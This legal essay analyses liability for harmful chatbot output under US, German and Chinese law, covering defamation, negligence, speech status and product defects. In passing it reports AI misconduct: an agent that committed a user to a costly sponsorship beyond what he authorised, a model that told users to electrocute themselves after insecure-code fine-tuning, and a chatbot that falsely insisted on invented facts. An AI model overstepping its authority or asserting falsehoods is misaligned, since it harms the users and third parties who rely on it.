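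Often both the service and its users help create the content. Many courts then ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what makes it unlawful. The leading case, from 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a flatmate-finding website that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. A federal appeals court denied the website immunity for these compulsory questions and for the profiles and searches built on them, but granted it for a box in which users could write whatever they liked.

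The argument for protecting chatbots is that a model learned everything it writes from other people's text and writes only when a user asks. Search engines also rearrange other people's words automatically. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result joined fragments from two unrelated court cases, so that a man's name appeared right after the words "indecency with a child". As with the accountant, a machine had linked him to a crime he had nothing to do with. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google.

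Every word in O'Kroley's search result came from an existing document, and Google only cut and displayed the text, but no document contains the accountant's conviction. The AI company's training set the probabilities, its program drew the words, and the shop owner asked only whether the accountant was reliable. No other person supplied the false conviction, which makes the sentence unlawful. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text of this kind goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. The Court then decided the case without interpreting the statute.

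In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) oppose blanket immunity but argue that the answer depends on how a system works. On their approach, a chatbot that quotes a retrieved web page has a better claim to protection than one that composes an answer from its weights. They also warn that courts will influence how developers design systems. For example, if only quotation gets protection, developers will have a reason to make models quote more, which would help the accountant but could lead to more disputes like GEMA's.

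American courts have had few chances to decide this question. Most defamation suits over chatbots ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before a court ruled on the substance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision like the ones from Hamm and Canada. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over a false accusation by ChatGPT, which suggests its lawyers doubted it would help much.

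The closest rulings are about social media. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Hilbert describes, a federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside Section 230. Other appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the split. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge held that Section 230 protects publishing decisions but not design decisions, such as beauty filters, and a jury later found against Meta and Google. If *Anderson* is right, the accountant's case is easier, because a company that composes a sentence does more than one that recommends somebody else's video.

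### Is the company speaking at all?

If what a chatbot says is the company's own statement, the company may claim a constitutional right to say it. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, limits how legislators and courts can restrict speech, including through damages. Whether it covers a chatbot's output depends partly on the unpredictability that also makes the output hard to control.

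Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that a company doesn't speak through a model if it can't know what the model will say. As Hilbert explains, they find that American case law implicitly requires "speech certainty", meaning that a speaker must know what they are saying when they say it. Someone who writes an ordinary program knows what text it will display, but an engineer who trains a language model doesn't know what it will tell a particular user. An older test for expressive conduct supports the same conclusion because it requires an intention to convey a particular message.

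The argument depends on the company not knowing what the model will say, rather than on the output being random. By switching off random sampling, engineers can make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but nobody at the company would know that answer until the program had computed it. This change alone would therefore not make the provider a speaker in this sense.

There are good objections to such a strict requirement. A radio station that broadcasts live calls doesn't know what a caller will say, but few people would say the programme isn't speech. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade in Boston, the Supreme Court also held that the organisers didn't need a narrow, clearly stated message to have First Amendment protection. Hilbert mentions research in which brain activity came a few hundred milliseconds before people were aware of their intention to act, so human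 speakers may not meet the standard either. This objection isn't very convincing, because a person can usually recognise a sentence as their own and take it back.

Hilbert argues that an output combines many people's intentions, from the choice of a training goal to the deployer's instructions and the user's prompt. This view may help a court divide responsibility between companies, but it doesn't identify a speaker. An engineer who chooses next-token prediction as the training goal doesn't intend to call anyone a fraudster.

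The Supreme Court decision that companies are most likely to cite is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which held that platforms exercise protected editorial judgment when they select and arrange other people's posts. The majority expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that handing such decisions to an AI tool might change the analysis. Bloomberg Government's article therefore overstates the ruling when it says the Court thought it irrelevant whether people or algorithms made those judgments.

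Another argument doesn't depend on who is speaking, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling protected the people who wanted to read it, whatever rights the foreign senders had. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) apply the same idea to chatbots. Users want to read the answers and often use them in their own writing, so a law that restricts the output can violate users' rights even if the model has no rights and the company intended no message.

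A federal court in Florida considered both arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's death against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. But she declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so her ruling left the question open. It does show that a company has to explain why its output is speech, and that relying on users' rights may not be enough.

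### The price of not knowing

A provider can argue that it wasn't careless because it couldn't have known what its model would write, but this weakens its claim that the output is its own speech. If it argues instead that the output expresses its editorial choices, it strengthens its constitutional defence but makes it harder to call the output an accident for which it isn't responsible.

A provider that denies its chatbot is speaking would have more trouble relying on the First Amendment, and plaintiffs could more easily treat the chatbot as an ordinary product. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the First Amendment has barred American states from imposing liability for defamation without some fault, at least on matters of public concern. Whether plaintiffs want the output to count as speech depends on their claim. The accountant needs a statement for his defamation claim, but a plaintiff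 who sues over a defective product would prefer that the court find no speech.

The Munich court avoided this conflict by using different tests for responsibility and protection. It attributed the overviews to Google because Google offered the feature and could influence its algorithms. When weighing Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, the court gave Google's side less weight because an opinion from the model was "the result of an algorithm" and not a conviction anyone held. These rulings are consistent, even though Google lost on both points, because someone can be responsible for a sentence without having meant it, as a newspaper is when a misprint identifies a witness as a suspect.

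An American court could draw a similar line by looking at what a law or a damages award would restrict. A provider chooses how its model handles politics or religion, and can defend those choices as its own without knowing each sentence in advance. A law requiring chatbots to praise the government would override such choices and deprive users of answers they want. The provider made no such choice about the accountant's supposed conviction, and a false answer was of no use to the shop owner, who wanted to know whether the accountant was reliable.

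## Is a provider careless if it knew errors would happen but not which ones?

If a court decides that the sentence about the accountant was the AI company's own statement, he would usually still have to show that the company was at fault to get damages. The company can reply that it wasn't negligent, because negligence law makes people pay only for harm they could have foreseen, and nobody could have foreseen that its model would write that sentence.

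A provider can be careless even if it couldn't have predicted the exact sentence its model produced, because courts don't ask whether the defendant could have foreseen every detail.

### How precisely must a company foresee the harm?

A driver who reads messages at the wheel doesn't know which pedestrian she will hit, and no court would excuse her for not knowing. It is enough that she could have foreseen the kind of harm. But any accident can be described as several kinds of harm, and each side's lawyer will choose the description that helps their case.

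Any harm is unforeseeable if described in enough detail and foreseeable if described broadly enough. In the accountant's case, nobody expected a chatbot to tell a bakery owner one afternoon that a particular man had a fraud conviction from 2019. But people in the industry do expect chatbots to falsely accuse named people of crimes, and an even broader description of the case is that a product harmed somebody.

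Two British cases from the 1960s show how much can depend on this choice. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left a manhole open in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, severely burning an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but held the employer not liable because it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

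The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, offers a partial answer. It limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. The harm should then be described as an engineer would have described it to justify a precaution. Engineers can design safeguards against false claims about living people, for instance by training a model to answer "I don't know", but not against harm in general or against one sentence about one man. Described as the result of a false claim about a living person, the harm to the accountant was foreseeable.

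Plaintiffs' lawyers already make claims at this middle level. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes a complaint against OpenAI in which the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o's design created a foreseeable risk of "harmful conduct directed at identifiable individuals". The phrase describes a type of victim without specifying who the victims will be.

The company's argument that it could not foresee the harm is much stronger when the kind of harm is new. Before researchers reported emergent misalignment in early 2025, a business that fine-tuned a model on insecure code had little reason to expect that the model would tell users to electrocute themselves. A business that did the same today would have trouble claiming that it could not foresee such advice. This defence weakens as researchers publish more about how models fail.

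### The maker of the die

In an October 2026 article in the journal *PNAS*, Hilbert traces the company's responsibility to the odds it created. He compares a language model to a die. The maker of a one-sided die knows what it will show, but the maker of a fair six-sided die has chosen only the odds. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. The maker can't say when this will happen or to whom, but can calculate that it will happen about once in 1,300 sets of five rolls. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the chance of rolling one particular number five times. The chance for any number is 0.08%.) If a million people each roll five times, about 770 will suffer the damage.

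In this comparison, a language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides, and the company set the odds through its choice of training data, architecture and safety training. Hilbert concludes that randomness by design "does not defeat culpability". The company is responsible for the whole distribution of outputs, and how much it is to blame depends on what it knew, or should have known, about the rare and harmful ones. A court would then ask whether a reasonable safer design was available to the company and whether it disclosed the risk.

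This is a good answer to a company that says it didn't know which particular sentence would be wrong. But if blame strictly followed knowledge, every provider would look worse than negligent, because a company that serves a billion answers knows that some will be false. Skyscraper builders similarly know from accident statistics that large projects injure workers, and American courts don't generally treat that knowledge as intent to injure. Statistical knowledge makes the harm foreseeable, but a plaintiff still has to show what the company should have done about it.

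Hilbert also suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker of the die to the person who rolls it. This works for a user who chose to take the risk. But the accountant never used the chatbot, so he could not protect himself by heeding a warning on the screen. The warning could help him only if it stopped the shop owner from believing the answer.

### When several companies could foresee the harm

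The AI company and the directory both knew that models invent facts, and perhaps the shop owner did too. Yao (2026) raises this difficulty in *Acting with AI*, a paper about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Yao accepts that failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody can foresee the particular one. This helps establish some duty of care, but it doesn't determine how a court should divide the fault among a developer, a deployer and a user who could all have foreseen such failures.

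Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find the step at which the system went beyond the task the user had authorised. One example in the paper comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't afford this, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, so a court would find the point in the log where it committed him to the payment and check whether it had asked him first. Yao wants developers to build agents that confirm the limits of their authority and keep the records a court would need.

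A log of the accountant's case would show that the shop owner asked a neutral question, which largely clears her, and whether the directory had instructed the model to avoid people's criminal records. It wouldn't show whether the AI company could have trained the model to answer "I don't know", because the company made its training decisions long before the conversation. Yao's method is therefore better at separating the user's fault from the companies' than at dividing fault between the companies.

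Hilbert would apportion fault according to how much each party's decisions shaped the harmful output, but he concedes that this will be hard for a plaintiff to prove along a chain of suppliers. He points to American law on cleaning up polluted land as one possible model. Under that law, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. That would help the accountant, since only the companies have the records.

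### How much care is enough?

Every car maker foresees crashes, and selling cars isn't careless. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant left out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

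$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a chatbot causes 20 serious harms a year, at an average of $1 million each. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would prevent eight of them, saving $8 million, so a provider that leaves it out is careless. A stricter safeguard would cost another $10 million a year and prevent five of the remaining 12 harms, saving only $5 million, so a reasonable provider can leave it out. A provider that adds only the first safeguard has taken all the care the formula requires, but the 12 people still harmed each year can't recover any of their combined $12 million in losses through a negligence claim.

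A plaintiff's lawyer might present the two safeguards as a package that costs $12 million and prevents $13 million of harm. The arithmetic is correct, but the cheap safeguard prevents most of that harm. The total cost of harm and precautions is $20 million with no safeguards, $14 million with the cheap one and $19 million with both. Adding the second safeguard therefore costs $5 million more than it saves, which is why each safeguard's cost should be compared with the harm that it prevents.

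The provider needs only the expected number of harms and the average loss to apply the formula, but its forecast of harms may be wrong. If the true number were more than twice the forecast, the $10 million safeguard would prevent more than ten harms, and the provider would have to adopt it. OpenAI's best forecasts are often off by at least a factor of two. The cheap safeguard would remain worthwhile unless the forecast was more than four times the true number.

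Rare harm can also justify expensive precautions if it is bad enough. Hilbert gives the example of hijackings, which have affected about one in two million American flights since 1961. Most people would still say that risk justifies airport security.

Courts seldom have such precise figures, and juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done. The burden also includes more than money, because a strict filter blocks some true warnings and somebody has to decide what those are worth.

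Unpredictability helps the provider again when the plaintiff has to prove causation. Suppose the provider carelessly left out the cheap safeguard, which would have spared eight of the 20 people who sued. A plaintiff normally has to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented their own injury, so if that 40% figure were the only evidence, all 20 would lose. They would all win if the safeguard would have prevented 11 of the injuries. Many American courts award partial damages for a lost chance of recovery in medical cases, but they have mostly confined this to medicine.

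A plaintiff might do better with the saved conversation, because an expert could run the same prompt 1,000 times with the safeguard and 1,000 times without it. If the false accusation appeared 50 times without the safeguard and twice with it, the plaintiff would have good evidence about his own case. But he would need the provider's model to run the test. Hilbert's remedy is to presume a system defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and to make the company prove that it took adequate care.

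### Two providers that won

The most important American decision on whether a provider was careless is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a Georgia trial court in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Although Riehl established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up, Walters sued OpenAI.

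OpenAI won without a trial on three independent grounds, according to Inforrm, a British media law blog: a reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the answer as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Walters had admitted at his deposition that the answer caused him no actual loss.

To decide whether OpenAI was at fault, the court asked what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. Walters offered no evidence of that standard or of OpenAI's failure to meet it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care would then protect a company from liability for its model's mistakes. Goldman,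 a law professor, quotes the passage in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The court also found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. It cited the company's "industry-leading efforts" to make hallucinations less likely and its "robust and recurrent warnings" to users, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

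The court was right that knowing about errors isn't the same as being careless. This also follows from the Hand formula, under which a provider can expect 12 harms a year and still have done enough. The finding that OpenAI took enough care has less support, because OpenAI's expert testified about the company's efforts and Walters called no one to contradict him. A plaintiff whose expert could name an affordable safeguard that OpenAI had left out would have a much better case. Goldman thinks the suit was hopeless but worries that a company as large as OpenAI essentially sets its own industry standard and so will probably always meet it.

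In ordinary negligence cases, American courts don't let an industry set its own standard. Judge Hand again wrote the leading opinion, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry them, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The accountant would want the court to apply this rule to chatbots, because a standard based on what a typical publisher does would make his case harder to prove.

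AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, approves of the *Walters* ruling because it thinks the ruling rewards companies for warning users and for working to reduce errors. Whether the ruling rewards both depends on how later courts read it. A warning costs almost nothing, while retraining a model is expensive, so a company that could satisfy a court with warnings alone would have little legal reason to retrain.

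Warnings worked in *Walters* partly because Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. But the shop owner believed the answer and hired someone else. Inforrm expects the court's assumption that readers are sceptical to become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI. Better models add to this problem, because a user who hasn't seen a chatbot make an error in months probably won't check what it says about an accountant.

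The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in China's first case about a chatbot's hallucination. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), a report in a Chinese court newspaper, describes how a user named Liang asked a chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university. It gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, its reply still stated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions page, its reply acknowledged the mistake and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

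The court held that the offer of compensation didn't bind the company, because a chatbot can't make legal promises and Liang had no good reason to rely on the offer. It then applied ordinary fault-based liability and described three duties. The provider must strictly screen out illegal content. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual accuracy measures, such as retrieving documents before answering.

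The court found that the company had met these duties. Its warnings appeared on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and it used document retrieval. Liang also failed to prove that he had missed a chance to apply or lost any money. Neither side appealed. The court announced the result on December 29, 2025, but the full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

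Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whom Song and Wu quote, says a provider must prevent its model from producing forbidden content and is at fault as soon as the model produces any. For accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort. The court's reasoning therefore excuses an unpredictable error about a campus but not an equally unpredictable answer that breaks the law. CTILS adds that the court would expect more from providers of chatbots for healthcare, counselling or companionship.

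Even in Hangzhou, the accountant would have a somewhat better case than Liang. The court examined the company's duties so closely because Liang claimed only economic loss, which it contrasted with violations of stronger rights, such as personality rights. In Chinese law, these include the right to reputation. Liang was also a user who had seen the warnings.

Neither decision settles how a court should rule when a chatbot's false statement has cost someone a great deal of money. Walters and Liang couldn't show any loss, and both opposed companies that had evidence of their precautions.

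### Should a company be afraid of its own tests?

Before an American trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery. A provider's documents may include test results, counts of false answers and messages in which engineers discuss them. These can show what the company knew.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous in rear-end collisions, and there was evidence that the company could have fixed it cheaply but delayed.

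The tests hurt Ford because they came with evidence of an affordable repair. After *Walters*, a count of hallucinations shouldn't be enough to prove negligence. A provider would be in much more danger if its records showed that engineers had reported a problem and proposed a reasonably priced safeguard, and that management had refused it. For the same reason, a plaintiff's lawyer would be interested in OpenAI's public admission that it didn't treat bad results on hallucination tests as a direct reason to stop a launch.

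A company might conclude that it is legally safer not to test, because if it has no results, a plaintiff will find it harder to prove that it knowingly took a risk. Courts often require that proof before they award punitive damages on top of ordinary ones. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Most courts don't extend this protection to the tests or investigations behind the repair.

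Ignorance is a poor defence, however, because courts also ask what the company should have known. Outsiders can estimate a model's failure rate from public conversations, so a large provider could hardly argue that it couldn't measure its own. A provider that had never tested its model would also have trouble proving that it took care. OpenAI won *Walters* with an expert's account of its efforts to reduce errors, and the Hangzhou company relied on its security assessments and safeguards.

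So a provider that tests and then adopts the affordable safeguards faces fairly little legal risk from its internal records. Providers are probably most tempted to avoid testing when a test might reveal an affordable fix they don't want to make, such as one that makes a popular chatbot less entertaining. Hilbert's scheme could strengthen that temptation if courts punished companies much more heavily for risks they knew about than for risks they should have discovered.

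### After somebody complains

Once someone reports a false statement, the provider can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Eugene Volokh, who calls disputes of this kind "Large Libel Models" cases, has argued since 2023 that a company can be liable if it learns of a specific falsehood about someone and doesn't act to stop its model from repeating it. The Hand formula supports the same conclusion, because a statement the model has already made is fairly likely to recur and blocking one claim about one person is usually cheap.

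Walters had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. According to Goldman, this alone ruled out punitive damages. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google repeatedly before he sued. In December 2023, he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she hadn't been able to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI made after those letters, including several claims that women had accused him of sexual assault.

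On July 24, 2026, Delaware Judge Adams allowed *Starbuck v. Google LLC* to go ahead. The ruling treats Starbuck as a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams reasoned that the letters might have described the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. She distinguished *Walters*, where the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

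Her ruling was not a finding against Google. At this stage in Delaware, a plaintiff's allegations only have to describe a possible case, and Adams hadn't seen the letters. She also refused to disregard some very weak allegations. Starbuck says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and to spreading false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he accuses of constantly lying about him. The objection is strong, because the model generates statements about its own design the same way it generates everything else, but the judge left it for discovery.

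Google also complained that Starbuck hadn't explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding precedent that required Starbuck to explain this yet, but the trial may depend on his explanation. The 22 statements varied widely. Some concern sexual assault, others concern the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and the last is an accusation that he shot a man in the leg. A filter built from a letter about the assault claims would have missed the shooting claim, while a filter on every accusation of crime that mentions Starbuck would have caught both. The court may therefore have to decide how broadly Google should have understood his complaints.

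Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. He later dropped that case, according to *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Leonard, 2026), so the court did not rule on what a company must do after a complaint.

A Minnesota case may be a better guide for private plaintiffs with real losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued Google in March 2025 over a false claim in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general had sued the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim, even though Wolf River's chief executive told him it was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes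 the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. If the court agrees that Wolf River is a private plaintiff, the company may need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses.

Google tried to move the case to federal court after the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. Google says it fixed the error quickly, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the claim was still appearing on November 11, 2025, eight months after the lawsuit began. If Wolf River can prove this, Google will have to explain why it couldn't suppress a statement it had known about since at least March 2025.

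A complaint would come too late for the accountant to keep the shop owner as a customer, but it would strengthen his case if the chatbot repeated the accusation to another customer. A duty to act on complaints could also lead providers to block true answers, because people with real fraud convictions could complain too, and blocking an answer takes less work than looking up a court record.

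## Is a rare harmful output a product defect?

A company that took every reasonable precaution should win a negligence case, but it can still lose a product defect case, because strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness. This is one reason the families in the most serious American lawsuits against chatbot companies describe the chatbots as products.

The accountant would get little from this kind of claim, because it generally covers personal injury and property damage, and he lost customers and his reputation. It matters more to people who relied on a chatbot for medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive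 blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Both cases are in California state courts.

### Is a chatbot a product at all?

The older American definition of a product gives tangible examples, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adds things like electricity, if people buy and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Courts usually don't treat ideas and information as products, and they judge services, such as medical treatment, by the standard of reasonable care.

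In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, partly because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much as they use a compass. The court added that software might also be a product if it fails to give the result it was designed for.

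Someone who asks a chatbot for a safe dose of a medicine uses the answer much as a pilot uses a chart, while someone who asks for arguments about free will uses it more like a book. Because the same model answers both, neither comparison fits all of the chatbot's uses.

OpenAI's filings in the California cases describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). ChatGPT does resemble a service in that it writes a new answer for each user, on computers that OpenAI runs. But unlike a doctor, who adapts treatment to a patient she has examined, OpenAI supplies the same model to millions of people, who can't inspect it. OpenAI can also spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, as a manufacturer can. Florida's highest court applies strict liability to companies that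 lease out goods, so it may not matter that ChatGPT's users never own the software.

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. EU legislators have settled the question by statute. American judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California state judge found Facebook as a whole "more akin to a service than a product". That same year, a federal judge in California refused to classify whole platforms and examined each disputed function separately.

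### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the main ruling on chatbots, the court also considered the product's functions separately. The case concerns Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations were often romantic and sometimes sexual. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

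In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) had to assume that these allegations were true because the companies had asked it to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Judge Anne Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

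Some of Garcia's complaints were of the same kind. She alleged that Character.AI didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Other complaints were about what the characters had said. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

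This line is easy to draw for a missing age check but harder to draw for a language model's behaviour. Training a model to play a devoted lover is a design choice, but users see that choice only in the words the model produces. A judge might have called the last few messages expression if Garcia had complained only about them, but the same messages would be evidence of a defective design if she complained that the company trained its model to talk to children that way. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have good reason to focus on the training rather than on individual messages.

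In *Bogard v. TikTok*, which the law firm Dechert summarises, parents claimed that TikTok's and YouTube's tools for reporting harmful videos were defective because videos stayed up after they had reported them. In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi accepted that a reporting tool could be a product, but she dismissed the claims because the parents were really objecting to the companies' decisions about particular videos. A court could similarly treat an objection to one chatbot answer as an objection to content rather than to a defect in the product. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's software produces the answer, and nobody at the company decides what it will be.

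Conway also let claims against Google go ahead. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying technology and computing services tailored to Character.AI. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Similarly, the AI company behind the directory's chatbot probably wouldn't be liable just for renting out a sound general model, but it might be if it had helped to design the chatbot.

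On January 7, 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. They didn't disclose the terms. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports.

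So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that it was a product. In July 2025, Conway had refused to allow an early appeal. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned after her first ruling that such intermediate wins might give plaintiffs "false hope". The ruling is still the most detailed available, but other courts don't have to follow it.

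### A bad copy or a bad design

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must say whether the fault lies in one copy or in the design that every copy shares. In the California case *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Under modern strict liability, a bottler is liable for such a manufacturing defect even if it inspected every bottle as carefully as anyone could and only one in a million explodes.

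A rare bad answer resembles that bottle. Suppose a chatbot gives the right dose 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. California's highest court has described a product with a manufacturing defect as one that differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other supposedly identical units, and the dangerous answer differs from both. If each answer counted as a unit, the provider would have to pay for every injury caused by a wrong one, however unpredictable its model was.

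Courts will probably not treat a rare harmful output as a manufacturing defect, because every user gets the same model. A program that draws an improbable token is working as designed, just as a fair die is when it lands on six. The phrase "intended result" doesn't settle the matter either. No manufacturer intends its products to hurt people, so if unintended harm were enough, every dangerous design would be a manufacturing defect.

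Medicines are a better comparison than bottles. A well-made drug may cause a severe reaction in one patient in 100,000. The pills are identical, and the harm comes from the combination of pill and patient, so courts look at the drug's design and its warnings. With a language model, the harm comes from the combination of the weights, the prompt and random sampling. Makers of prescription drugs often escape strict liability for unavoidable side effects if they warn properly, and AI companies might want the same treatment. But regulators evaluate a prescription drug before it goes on sale and a doctor decides who should take it, while a consumer chatbot usually has neither safeguard.

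True manufacturing defects are possible. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration on some of its servers had occasionally given a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. If such an error had changed a drug dose in an answer and a user had been injured as a result, the user would have had a good manufacturing-defect claim, because those servers had departed from the design the others followed.

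In most cases, then, the plaintiff has to show that the design was defective, and a bad answer isn't enough to prove that.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff usually has to name a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change the company could have made at the time that would have reduced the danger without adding too much expense or making the product too much less useful.

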